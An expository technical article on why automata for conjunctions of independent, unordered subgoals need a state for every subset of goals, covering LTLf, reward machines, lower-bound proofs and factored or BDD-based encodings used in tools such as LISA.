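# State explosion in task automata for conjunctions of independent subgoals

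## Unordered subgoals, temporal formulas and task automata

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that records how much of a task an agent has completed. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, use these machines to specify tasks with several parts. The user often writes the task as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, and software translates the formula into the machine. The machine can be far larger than the formula. When a task consists of independent subgoals joined by "and" that can be completed in any order, each extra subgoal adds a few symbols to the formula but can double the number of states in the machine. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

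A robot moves up, down, left or right at each step on a grid of 100 cells. Three cells hold items and one holds a hazard. The robot must collect all three items, in any order, and never step on the hazard. It observes only which cell it is in. Item cells never run out, so the robot can pick up a second copy if it returns to one, which neither helps nor hurts.

Such tasks are common in robotics. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) derives a catalogue of 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. One pattern, "visit", requires a robot to reach a set of locations in an unspecified order. Another, "global avoidance", requires it to avoid something throughout the mission. The task of the robot with three items and a hazard combines these two patterns. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina,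 Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar task, in which a robot on a grid must bring every box to a station. Each box disappears when the robot takes it, so a second visit to the same cell produces no event.

### Events, labels and traces

The robot's position changes with almost every move, but only four events matter to the task. The propositions p1, p2 and p3 represent picking up items 1, 2 and 3, and b represents stepping on the hazard. Each proposition is true or false at any given step. A labelling function takes a move (the old cell, the action and the new cell) and returns its label, which is the set of propositions that are true after the move. Entering the cell of item 2 gives the label {p2}, and entering an empty cell gives the empty label {}.

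A trace is the sequence of labels an agent produces in one episode, or attempt at the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot on an office grid must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The robot steps onto the coffee machine, steps back, and walks two cells down to the office. The trace is {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. It has five labels for four moves because the first label describes the starting cell.

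Parac and colleagues sort traces by outcome into goal, dead-end and incomplete traces. In the three-item task, a goal trace contains p1, p2 and p3 and no b. A dead-end trace contains b, after which the robot can no longer complete the task. All other traces are incomplete. This sorting works only if the labels contain enough information to determine the reward and when the episode ends, a condition that Parac and colleagues state explicitly. They study sensors that sometimes report the wrong event, but the robot in the three-item task has perfect sensors.

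### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, dates from the 1970s. Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs, and they read its formulas over infinite sequences. LTLf keeps the same syntax and reads the formulas over finite traces, which suits tasks that end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the exact semantics. A formula is true or false at each position of a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first position. Four operators are enough for what follows:

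- φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true at a position if both φ and ψ are true there.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ is true at that position or at some later one.
- G φ ("always φ") is true if φ is true at that position and at every later one up to the end of the trace.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ is true at that position or at some later one, and φ is true at every position before that, counting from the current one.

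The core grammar, as in *DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on building temporal logic into neural networks, has "until" (U), "and", "not" (¬) and "next" (X). The three-item task does not need X. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

The robot's task is then

F p1 ∧ F p2 ∧ F p3 ∧ G ¬b.

Each part of the form F p is a reach goal, which the robot meets once the event p happens. The part G ¬b is an avoid goal, which the robot meets if b never happens.

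The length of a formula is the number of symbols in it, counting each proposition as one symbol and ignoring brackets. The formula above has length 12. Each further item adds three symbols, such as "∧ F p4" for the fourth, so the length for n items is 3n + 3. A robot with ten items to collect needs a formula of 33 symbols. Writing F p in full as "true U p" takes four symbols per item instead of three, but the length still grows linearly with n.

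The order of collection is free because the F operators are joined by conjunction. Nesting them changes the task. Menghi and colleagues discuss the requirement that a robot visit "the kitchen and the office", which may or may not mean in that order. An engineer who wants that order might write F(kitchen ∧ F office). This formula requires an office visit no earlier than some kitchen visit, but it still lets the robot visit the office beforehand. To prevent that, the engineer adds the "until" formula (¬office) U kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has reached the kitchen.

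Some formulas change meaning between infinite and finite traces. Over an infinite trace, G F p requires p to be true infinitely often, and Menghi and colleagues use it to specify patrols. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that over a finite trace the same formula only requires p to be true at the last position. A patrol of two rooms would then require the robot to finish in both rooms at once. Reach goals and avoid goals keep their meaning because neither nests F and G.

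### The task as an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a set of possible inputs, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and input, and a set of accepting states. It processes a trace one label at a time and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, but some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) give the example of toggling a light switch an even number of times, which a DFA can check but LTLf cannot express. The size of a DFA is its number of states. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (2023) also uses this measure.

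The automaton for the three-item task has nine states. Eight of them are subset states, one for each set of items that the robot may have collected so far: the empty set ∅, the single items {1}, {2} and {3}, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, and the full set {1,2,3}. The ninth is a failure state. The automaton starts in ∅, and its only accepting state is {1,2,3}. If S is the current subset state and L is the next label, the transition rule is:

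- if L contains b, go to the failure state;
- otherwise, go to S together with every item i for which L contains pi.

From the failure state every label leads back to the failure state.

The eight subset states correspond to the corners of a cube, with ∅ diagonally opposite {1,2,3}. Each of the cube's twelve edges is an arrow for picking up one new item. Six paths follow the arrows from ∅ to {1,2,3}, one for each order in which the robot can collect the items. Every corner also has an arrow to the failure state and a loop back to itself for labels that add no new item.

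Suppose the robot picks up item 2, crosses an empty cell to item 1, returns the same way to item 2's cell, and steps from there onto item 3. The automaton runs as follows.

| What the robot does | Label | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on an empty cell | {} | ∅ |
| Enters the cell of item 2 | {p2} | {2} |
| Enters an empty cell | {} | {2} |
| Enters the cell of item 1 | {p1} | {1,2} |
| Returns to the empty cell | {} | {1,2} |
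| Enters the cell of item 2 again | {p2} | {1,2} |
| Enters the cell of item 3 | {p3} | {1,2,3} |

The run ends in the accepting state, so the trace satisfies the formula. If the robot had collected item 1 before item 2, the automaton would have passed through {1} instead of {2} and still reached {1,2}. From then on, its state does not depend on which item the robot collected first. If the robot had stepped on the hazard at any point, the automaton would have gone to the failure state and stayed there, whatever the robot collected afterwards.

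### Reward machines

A DFA only accepts or rejects, so it doesn't provide the numerical rewards that reinforcement learning requires. A reward machine is a DFA whose transitions also output rewards. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, and one of its first examples was an unordered task in which a robot fetches coffee and mail, in either order, and takes both to an office. A longer paper, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022), revised the definition. Under the revised definition, a reward machine has a set of states, a start state, a set of terminal states that end the episode, a transition function over labels, and a function that determines the reward. In general, that reward may depend on the details of the robot's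 move. A "simple" reward machine gives a fixed reward for each state and label, which is enough for the three-item task. The machine for that task gives 1 for any move that completes the full set {1,2,3} and 0 for every other move.

Once the robot has all three items, the formula remains true after every further safe step, so a machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the formula is true would keep giving it. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in a coffee delivery task by adding a clause to the formula so that the robot cannot earn the reward twice. For the three items, it is enough to make {1,2,3} a terminal state, so that the episode ends there.

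People write reward machines by hand, compile them from a formula, or learn them from traces, as Parac and colleagues do. Camacho and colleagues describe compiling a formula into a DFA, then attaching rewards to turn the DFA into a reward machine. They proposed reward machines as a common format for many specification languages, including LTLf, so that one learning algorithm could work with all of them.

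### Why the learning agent needs the automaton

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward that depends only on the current move. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less in this total.

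The three-item task does not fit this model if the state is just the robot's cell. The same move onto item 3 earns a reward of 1 if the robot already has items 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise, so the reward depends on history, which makes it non-Markovian. Good behaviour depends on history too. Suppose items 1 and 2 lie at the dead ends of two corridors, each one cell wide, and the robot starts between them. To fetch an item and leave, it must walk through the same corridor cell in both directions. A fixed rule that assigns one action to each cell would leave it stuck at the end of whichever corridor it entered first.

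The agent could base its choices on the whole trace so far, but the number of possible traces grows without limit as the episode goes on. The automaton reduces them to a small number of cases, since all traces that lead to the same automaton state leave the same work to do. So the agent learns over pairs ⟨s, u⟩, where s is the environment state and u is the automaton state. The set of these pairs is the product of the environment and the automaton. When the agent moves from s to s', the environment determines the probability of the move as before, and the move's label determines the next automaton state. The product is an ordinary MDP because the reward for a move depends only on the current pair and the action's result. Toro Icarte and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that a policy for the product earns the same expected return in the original task, and vice versa.

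This construction is older than reward machines. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) used automata to compile history-dependent rewards into a Markovian model, extending two earlier lines of work that used variants of LTL. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) restates a version for several rewarded formulas. Each formula has its own DFA, and a state of the product combines the current state of every DFA with the state of the environment.

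The size of the product matters because the agent has to learn what to do in each pair. Tabular Q-learning, a standard method, keeps one estimate of future reward for every combination of pair and action. It is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only if the agent keeps trying every combination indefinitely. On the 100-cell grid, leaving out the failure state, three items give 100 × 8 = 800 pairs and, with the robot's four moves, 3,200 estimates. Ten items give 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 pairs and 409,600 estimates, while the formula grows from 12 symbols to 33. Some pairs can never occur, such as standing on the cell of item 1 without having item 1, but the total still roughly doubles with each new item.

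Levina and colleagues state that N unordered subtasks require 2^N machine states, one for each subset. They add that an agent may have to explore up to N! orders of completion to find the best one, which is 6 orders for three subtasks and 3,628,800 for ten. They also say that writing out so many states by hand is tedious and error-prone.

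## Why the deterministic automaton needs a state for every subset

Levina and colleagues arrive at 2^N states by building one state for each subset of the subtasks. This is the size of one particular machine, but no other construction uses fewer states. Without the hazard, the task of collecting n items in any order is F p1 ∧ F p2 ∧ … ∧ F pn, and the smallest DFA for this formula has exactly 2^n states.

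### The proof for deterministic automata

The subset automaton from the three-item task, without its failure state, shows that 2^n states are enough. We must still show that no DFA with fewer states works.

Suppose two traces leave the robot with different sets of collected items, S and T. Some item i is in one set but not the other, and we can assume it is in S. Now suppose that in both traces the robot goes on to pick up exactly the items missing from S. (If S is already the full set, this extension is empty.) The first trace now contains every item, so it satisfies the formula. The second does not, because item i is neither in T nor in the extension. A DFA that was in the same state after both original traces would also be in the same state after both extended traces, so it would accept both or reject both. The DFA must therefore be in different states after the original traces. Since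 the robot can collect any of the 2^n possible sets, the DFA needs at least 2^n states.

For three items, the table lists each extension and the sets from which it completes the task.

| Items the robot picks up next | Sets from which this completes the task |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | all eight sets |
| 2 and 3 | {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} |
| 1 and 3 | {2}, {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} |
| 1 and 2 | {3}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} |
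| 3 | {1,2}, {1,2,3} |
| 2 | {1,3}, {1,2,3} |
| 1 | {2,3}, {1,2,3} |
| none | {1,2,3} |

The eight sets make 28 pairs, and for each pair at least one row contains one set and not the other. For example, picking up items 2 and 3 completes the task from {1} but not from {2}. That extension does not separate {1} from {1,2}, because it completes the task from both. Picking up item 3 alone separates them, because it completes the task from {1,2} but not from {1}, where item 2 is still missing.

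This argument applies the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two traces are equivalent if, whatever extension is added to both, either both satisfy the formula or neither does. The smallest DFA has one state for each class of equivalent traces. Glaister and Shallit (1996), in *A lower bound technique for the size of nondeterministic finite automata*, add that this DFA is unique apart from the names of its states. Minimising any correct DFA for the three items therefore produces the same cube.

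The proof depends on the subgoals being independent, meaning that the robot can collect any subset of the items and then collect the rest. If item 2 were in a locked room and item 1 were the key, the sets {2} and {2,3} would never occur, and six states would be enough for the possible traces.

One can also describe each state by the work that remains. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert do this for general LTL formulas in *From LTL to Deterministic Automata*, using a function that takes a formula and a label and returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. When the robot picks up item 2, F p1 ∧ F p2 ∧ F p3 becomes F p1 ∧ F p3. Each set of completed subgoals leaves a different agenda, or set of remaining subgoals, so there are still 2^n states.

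### Nondeterminism does not help

A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) can have several next states for the same state and label. It accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. Nondeterminism makes the automaton exponentially smaller for some tasks, but not for reach goals.

For each set S of items, let x_S be a trace in which the robot collects exactly the items in S, and let y_S be an extension in which it collects exactly the others. The combined trace x_S y_S satisfies the formula. If the extensions for two sets S and T are swapped, x_S y_T satisfies the formula only if S contains all of T, because y_T leaves out the items in T. Likewise, x_T y_S satisfies it only if T contains all of S. Both conditions hold only if S and T are equal, so for two different sets at least one of the swapped traces fails.

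Computer scientists call a collection of pairs with this property a fooling set. Jean-Camille Birget proved in 1992 that an NFA has at least as many states as the fooling set has pairs. *Nondeterministic state complexity of square root* (Onishchenko, 2026) restates this theorem and uses it for a different problem. To prove it, we choose an accepting run of the NFA on each x_S y_S and note the state between x_S and y_S. Suppose the runs for two different subsets S and T were in the same state at that point. The NFA could then follow either run up to the shared state and the other run from there on, so it would accept both swapped traces. But it should reject at least one of them, so the two runs cannot share that state. The 2^n pairs therefore require 2^n different states.

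Glaister and Shallit's own theorem is stricter and requires both swapped traces to fail. Some pairs here do not meet that condition. For example, if the robot has items 1 and 2 and then follows the extension meant for {1}, it picks up items 2 and 3 and completes the task. To meet the condition, none of the chosen sets could contain another. For ten items, the largest such collection is the 252 sets of five, so the theorem would give a lower bound of 252 states instead of 1,024.

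Alur and La Torre, in *Deterministic Generators and Games for Ltl Fragments*, prove the 2^n bound for automata that read infinite traces, again including nondeterministic ones. They also show that such an automaton must contain a path of at least n steps that never repeats a state. In the subset automaton, no such path is longer than n steps, because every step to a new state adds an item. With twenty items, an episode therefore passes through at most 21 of the 1,048,576 states.

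### Independent chains of subgoals

In *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński calculated the exact size of the smallest Büchi automaton for several common kinds of formula. Büchi automata, which may be nondeterministic, read infinite traces and accept a trace if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. For n reach goals, the smallest Büchi automaton has 2^n states, the same number as the smallest DFA.

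This is a special case of a more general result. Suppose a task consists of k chains, where chain i is a list of n_i events that must happen in order. The chains share no events, and the agent can switch between them freely. The smallest Büchi automaton then has

(n_1 + 1) × (n_2 + 1) × … × (n_k + 1)

states. Progress on chain i is a number from 0 to n_i, and the automaton needs a state for every combination of these numbers. The proof resembles the fooling-set argument. For each combination, Cichoń and colleagues construct a trace that reaches it and then finishes every chain. If the automaton had fewer states, two of these traces would share a state at the switch, and splicing their runs would produce an accepting run on a trace that skips a required event.

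A reach goal is a chain of length one, so n reach goals need 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^n states. The formula also covers tasks with partial ordering. Ten events in ten separate chains need 1,024 states. Arranged as five chains of two, they need 243; as two chains of five, 36; and as a single chain, 11. The number of states depends on how many independent chains there are and how long each one is, not just on the number of events. If a robot must pick up and then deliver each of ten boxes, and each delivery is a separate event, the task has ten chains of length two and needs 3^10 = 59,049 states.

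Translation software does not always find the smallest automaton. For two chains of three events, the smallest has 16 states, but when Cichoń and colleagues tested two translators of the time, LTL2BA produced an automaton with 25 states and Spot produced one with 31.

### Automata that require every branch to accept

An alternating automaton can split into several branches that each read the rest of the trace, and it can require every branch to accept. For n reach goals, it needs about n + 1 states. When it reads the first label, the start state splits into one branch for each item not in that label. The branch for item i stays in a single state until p_i occurs, then ends successfully. If any branch is still running when the trace ends, the automaton rejects the trace.

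Goals other than reach goals also have small alternating automata. De Giacomo and Vardi translate every formula of LDLf, an extension of LTLf, into an alternating automaton whose size is polynomial in the formula's length.

Nondeterminism gives an automaton a built-in "or", since one successful run is enough, but this saves no states for reach goals. A built-in "and", which requires every branch to succeed, reduces 2^n states to about n + 1. The exponential growth therefore comes from conjunction rather than determinism. After the first label, the branches still running in an automaton with "and" correspond exactly to the agenda. A DFA or NFA run has only one current state, so the automaton needs a different state for each possible agenda.

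### Which other tasks need exponentially many states

Small changes to the task can remove the exponential growth or bring it back. In the table, b_i is an event to avoid and g_i is an event that lifts a restriction.

| Task | Formula | States in the smallest automaton | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach all n, in any order | F p1 ∧ … ∧ F pn | 2^n | 1,024 |
| Avoid all n | G ¬b1 ∧ … ∧ G ¬bn | 2 | 2 |
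| Avoid at least one of n | G ¬b1 ∨ … ∨ G ¬bn | 2^n deterministic, about n nondeterministic | 1,024 or about 10 |
| Avoid each b_i until g_i | (¬b1 U g1) ∧ … ∧ (¬bn U gn) | 2^n + 1 | 1,025 |
| Pay once for each broken rule | none (reward machine) | 2^n | 1,024 |
| Reach all n in a fixed order | F(p1 ∧ F(p2 ∧ …)) | n + 1 | 11 |
| Reach each one infinitely often | G F p1 ∧ … ∧ G F pn | n + 1 (Büchi), or 1 with a richer acceptance condition | 11 or 1 |

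A robot that must avoid ten hazards has a single rule to follow, G ¬(b1 ∨ … ∨ b10), and its automaton needs only two states, one for "no hazard so far" and one for failure. Running a separate two-state automaton for each of n avoid goals produces 2^n combinations, but the 2^n − 1 combinations with a broken rule are equivalent and merge into one, because no later event can undo the failure. Combinations of reach goals do not merge in this way, because each leaves different work to do. Adding any number of avoid goals to n reach goals therefore adds only one state, which is why the three-item task with a hazard has nine states.

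The difference between reach and avoid goals matters for software that builds a large DFA out of small ones. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LISA, a tool that splits a formula at its "and" signs, translates each part into an automaton and combines the automata two at a time. LISA minimises the intermediate automata unless this takes too much computation. Minimisation reduces a product of avoid goals to two states, but it cannot shrink a product of reach goals, which is already minimal.

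Suppose the task is a choice between avoid goals, so the robot must leave at least one of the n hazards untouched. This is the opposite of touching all n. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a DFA gives a DFA for the opposite task, so the smallest one again has 2^n states. Alur and La Torre prove the corresponding fact for the automata they use on infinite traces. An NFA needs only n states, one start state for each hazard. The run from start state i continues as long as b_i does not occur, and the NFA accepts if any run lasts to the end of the trace. Swapping states does not generally give an NFA for the opposite task. In this case, determinism causes the exponential growth.

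Temporary restrictions can also require a state for every subset. Suppose there are n rooms and n keys, and the robot must stay out of room i until it has found key i. Entering a room too early is a permanent failure, as with an ordinary avoid goal. Before any failure, the automaton needs a separate state for each set of keys the robot may have found, because entering room 3, for example, is allowed only if the robot has found key 3. This gives 2^n states, plus one for failure. The formula ¬b_i U g_i also requires the robot to find key i eventually, but the count would be the same without that requirement.

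A reward machine might deduct one point the first time the robot breaks each of n rules and nothing for repeat offences. The episode continues after a violation, so the different sets of broken rules do not merge into a single failure state. If one set contains rule i and another does not, the machine must deduct nothing at the next occurrence of b_i in the first case and one point in the second, so it needs a separate state for each of the 2^n sets. One state would be enough if the machine deducted a point for every violation, and two would be enough if it deducted a point only for the first violation overall.

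When n events must occur in a fixed order, the automaton only needs to track how many have occurred so far. This is the single-chain case of the result by Cichoń and colleagues. If an event that comes too early should cause failure, the automaton needs one more state.

A robot on patrol may have to visit each of n rooms infinitely often. Cichoń and colleagues prove that the smallest Büchi automaton for this task has n + 1 states. The automaton can check the rooms in a fixed order even though the robot visits them in any order. It stays in its first state until the robot visits room 1, then in its second until the robot visits room 2, and so on. After room n it enters an accepting state, then returns to the start. A visit to room 3 has no effect while the automaton is in the state for room 1, but this is harmless because a successful patrol will visit room 3 again.

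*From LTL to Deterministic Automata* (2014), an earlier version of the work by Esparza and colleagues, points to the underlying reason. Some formulas do not depend on any finite beginning of the trace, so the part of the automaton that tracks the remaining formula has only one state. For example, a robot that must visit every room infinitely often still has to do so whatever it has done so far. But with reach goals, each new item changes the remaining formula.

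A more elaborate acceptance condition can reduce n + 1 states to one. The automaton has a single state with a loop for every label, and it accepts a trace if, for each i, the run infinitely often takes loops whose labels contain p_i. The number of conditions still grows with n. Esparza and colleagues give an example with three fairness constraints, which are requirements about what happens infinitely often. The standard translation produced more than a million states. An algorithm from 2012 produced an ordinary deterministic automaton with 462 states, and a one-state automaton when the acceptance condition applied to transitions.

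These savings apply only to infinite traces. Over finite traces, n such goals require only that all n events appear in the final label, which a two-state DFA can check.

### States and completion orders

For n reach goals, four quantities grow at very different rates.

| | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the formula (3n − 1) | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| States (2^n) | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
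| Single-event transitions (n × 2^(n−1)) | 80 | 5,120 | 10,485,760 |
| Completion orders (n!) | 120 | 3,628,800 | about 2.4 × 10^18 |

A single-event transition is one that adds exactly one new item. Each item has one such transition from each of the 2^(n−1) sets that lack it.

The number of states and the number of orders are easy to confuse because both grow quickly. On the cube for three items, the states are the corners and the orders are the paths. From four items on, there are more orders than states (24 and 16 for four items), because different paths pass through the same corner. With ten items, 120 different orders lead to the set {1,2,3,4,5}, and another 120 lead from there to the full set, but the automaton has only one state for that set. An automaton that also recorded the order of collection would need a state for every sequence of distinct items, including the empty one. For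 ten items, it would need 9,864,101 states instead of 1,024.

So the number of orders in which an agent could carry out the task, which Levina and colleagues give as n!, does not determine how much of the past the automaton has to record.

### The double-exponential worst case

Some LTLf formulas need far larger DFAs than a conjunction of reach goals does. *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of 2^O(n) on the size of an NFA equivalent to a formula of length n. The standard way to turn an NFA into a DFA creates a state for each set of NFA states, which can add a second exponential, for a worst case of roughly 2^(2^n) states. A conjunction of reach goals has only the first exponential, because its smallest NFA and smallest DFA are the same size.

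Alur and La Torre identify a point at which the second exponential appears. If a formula uses only F and "and" within its temporal parts, and combines those parts with "and", "or" and "not" only at the top level, it has a deterministic automaton of single-exponential size. Both reach goals and avoid goals belong to this class, because G ¬b is the negation of F b. Allowing "or" underneath F removes the guarantee. Their example is

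F((p1 ∨ F q1) ∧ … ∧ (pn ∨ F qn)).

This formula requires a moment at which, for every i, either p_i is true or q_i is true then or later. Each moment in the trace is a candidate and leaves its own set of q events to wait for. Only one candidate has to succeed, so the automaton has to track a collection of sets instead of a single set. For n = 10, there are 252 labels that contain exactly five of the ten p events. For each one, Alur and La Torre construct an extension that satisfies the formula if that label has occurred and violates it if not. A DFA must therefore distinguish every collection of these labels, which takes at least 2^252 states, or about 7 × 10^75. The formula has 50 symbols, while a conjunction of ten reach goals has 29 symbols and takes 1,024 states.

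Describing states by their remaining formulas leads to the same distinction. Esparza and colleagues show that a formula with m subformulas of a certain basic kind can leave at most 2^(2^m) different remaining formulas, because there are at most that many ways to combine the subformulas with "and" and "or". A conjunction of n reach goals can only lose members, so each remaining formula is a conjunction of a subset of the original goals, and there are only 2^n subsets.

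Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) corrected errors in some published worst-case formulas, designed to force double-exponential growth in the number of states, and computed the smallest deterministic automata for them. For a family of formulas whose length grows linearly with n, they found 12 states for n = 1, 82 for n = 2 and 2,240 for n = 3. At n = 4 the computer ran out of memory. The corresponding numbers for reach goals, from n = 1 to n = 4, are 2, 4, 8 and 16.

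All of those formulas are obligations, which are Boolean combinations of properties that generalise reach and avoid goals. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 262 obligations among 959 specifications from a synthesis competition. Over infinite traces, obligations have deterministic automata that software can minimise much like DFAs. But minimisation only removes redundant states, and Tourneur and Duret-Lutz measured automata that were already minimal.

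Recent work has not changed the general worst case. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) gives another family of linear-size LTL formulas, for which a DFA reading a finite-word version of the language needs at least 2^(2^n) states. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) presents a new translation from LTL that uses LTLf software and is still doubly exponential in the worst case.

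Pure-past LTL, discussed by Artale and colleagues, can avoid the second exponential. Its operators refer to earlier positions, and its formulas are evaluated at the end of the trace. Every formula in this logic has a DFA of at most single-exponential size. The collection task also has a short pure-past formula: "once p1, and once p2, …, and once pn". Using this formula does not make the smallest DFA smaller, because that DFA depends only on the set of traces, and both formulas describe the same set.

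According to Bansal and colleagues, the smallest DFAs for many specifications from real applications are rarely more than exponential in the length of the formula, but an exponential DFA can still be too large for a program that lists every state. For a conjunction of twenty reach goals, the program would have to list more than a million states.

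## The view that subgoals should stay in separate small automata

The 2^n states of the collection task come from combining n automata with two states each. On this view, a program should store the small automata separately and never write out the combined one. Ten items then take 20 states instead of 1,024, and an eleventh adds two states instead of another 1,024. A task automaton stored this way is called factored, and one that lists every state is called flat.

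### The product of small automata

The automaton for the reach goal F p1 has a start state, "waiting", and an accepting state, "done". It moves from waiting to done at the first label that contains p1 and then stays there. The automaton for the avoid goal G ¬b starts in an accepting state, "safe", and moves permanently to "failed" if b occurs.

The product of several automata runs all of them on the same trace. For automata A_1 to A_k with transition functions δ_1 to δ_k, a state of the product is a tuple (q_1, …, q_k) with one state from each. On reading a label L, the product moves to (δ_1(q_1, L), …, δ_k(q_k, L)). For a conjunction, the product accepts if every automaton is in an accepting state. For a disjunction, it has the same states and transitions but accepts if at least one automaton is in an accepting state.

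The table shows the three reach automata running on the trace from the earlier example, in which the robot collects item 2, then item 1, passes over item 2 again and finishes with item 3.

| Label | Automaton 1 | Automaton 2 | Automaton 3 | Matching subset state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | waiting | waiting | waiting | ∅ |
| {p2} | waiting | done | waiting | {2} |
| {} | waiting | done | waiting | {2} |
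| {p1} | done | done | waiting | {1,2} |
| {} | done | done | waiting | {1,2} |
| {p2} | done | done | waiting | {1,2} |
| {p3} | done | done | done | {1,2,3} |

A fourth automaton, for the hazard, stays in "safe" throughout, so all four accept. Together they have eight states, and their product has 16. Eight of those 16 contain "failed", and minimisation would merge them into the single failure state of the nine-state automaton. A factored automaton leaves them unmerged, but this takes no extra space because it never lists the combinations.

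### State bits and decision diagrams

A two-state automaton needs one bit of memory. Let x_i be 1 if the robot has collected item i and 0 otherwise. The update rule is

x_i′ = x_i ∨ p_i,

where x_i′ is the value after the current label. In words, bit i becomes true if it was already true or if event i occurs. The hazard has its own bit f, with the rule f′ = f ∨ b, and the automaton accepts when x_1 ∧ x_2 ∧ x_3 ∧ ¬f is true. Each new item adds one bit, one short rule and one term in the acceptance condition.

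Bansal and colleagues define a symbolic DFA as three Boolean formulas over state bits. The first is true only for the start state, the second for the accepting states, and the third, the transition relation, for each correct combination of current state, label and next state. A DFA with N states needs about log2 N bits. A program forms the product of two symbolic DFAs for a conjunction by giving them separate bits and joining each pair of corresponding formulas with "and".

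Programs usually store these formulas as binary decision diagrams, or BDDs. A BDD is a graph in which each node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for true and one for false. Every path ends at a terminal that gives the value of the formula. The program tests the variables in a fixed order, stores identical parts of the graph only once and skips tests that don't affect the result. For a given order, each Boolean function has exactly one such diagram.

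The transition relation for n items requires x_i′ = x_i ∨ p_i for every i. Suppose the diagram tests x_1, p_1 and x_1′, then x_2, p_2 and x_2′, and so on. Item 1 takes four nodes: one for x_1, one for p_1, and two for x_1′, because the correct new value may be 1 or 0. The path ends at "false" if x_1′ is wrong and otherwise continues to item 2, where the remaining tests don't depend on item 1. The whole diagram therefore has 4n nodes and two terminals, or 82 nodes in total for twenty items, compared with 1,048,576 states in the flat automaton.

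The order of the variables strongly affects the diagram's size. If the diagram tested all the old bits first, then all the events and then all the new bits, it would need at least 2^n nodes, because it would have to store the correct new value of every bit before checking any of them. BDD software can search for better orders as it runs, and Bansal and colleagues use this feature in LISA.

### How formula compilers use small automata

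Much of the software that turns LTLf formulas into DFAs comes from research on synthesis. A synthesis program looks for a controller that will satisfy a formula whatever its environment does. It treats the DFA as a game that the controller plays against the environment and wins by reaching an accepting state.

*Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) introduced Syft, an early tool that translates the formula into first-order logic and passes it to an older program, Mona, which builds a minimal DFA. Syft encodes the states as bits only after Mona has listed them all, so Mona still lists exponentially many states for a conjunction of reach goals.

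LISA splits a formula at its outermost "and" signs, starts from the resulting small DFAs, and repeatedly combines the two smallest. While the DFAs are small, it lists their states and minimises each product. It switches to encoding states in bits when the smaller of the next two DFAs has more than 800 states, or when the product of their sizes exceeds 2,500. Bansal and colleagues raised the second limit to 300,000 for one class of benchmarks. After the switch, LISA stops minimising. Bansal and colleagues found that minimisation usually reduced the number of states by a factor of two or three, which saves only one or two bits.

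Under these rules, LISA would write out all 1,024 states for ten reach goals. With twenty, it would combine the two-state automata until it had three DFAs with 16, 256 and 256 states. The next product would have 4,096 states, so LISA would instead encode the three DFAs in 4, 8 and 8 bits. Those DFAs have 528 states in total, whereas the full product would have 1,048,576. LISA stops minimising after this conversion, which does no harm because minimisation cannot shrink a product of reach goals. Conjunctions of avoid goals never trigger the conversion, since their minimised products stay at two states.

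Bansal and colleagues tested LISA on 454 formulas: 400 random conjunctions, 30 formulas about binary counters and 24 about the game of Nim. Each tool had one hour and 8 GB of memory per formula. LISA built a DFA for 372 formulas, compared with 338 for a version that always lists states and 307 for the Mona-based method. The gap was proportionally wider among formulas whose minimal DFA was known to have at least 100,000 states, of which the three methods solved 26, 16 and 8. A version that represented states with bits from the start did well on random formulas but poorly on the counters, where it had to combine many automata without minimising any of them.

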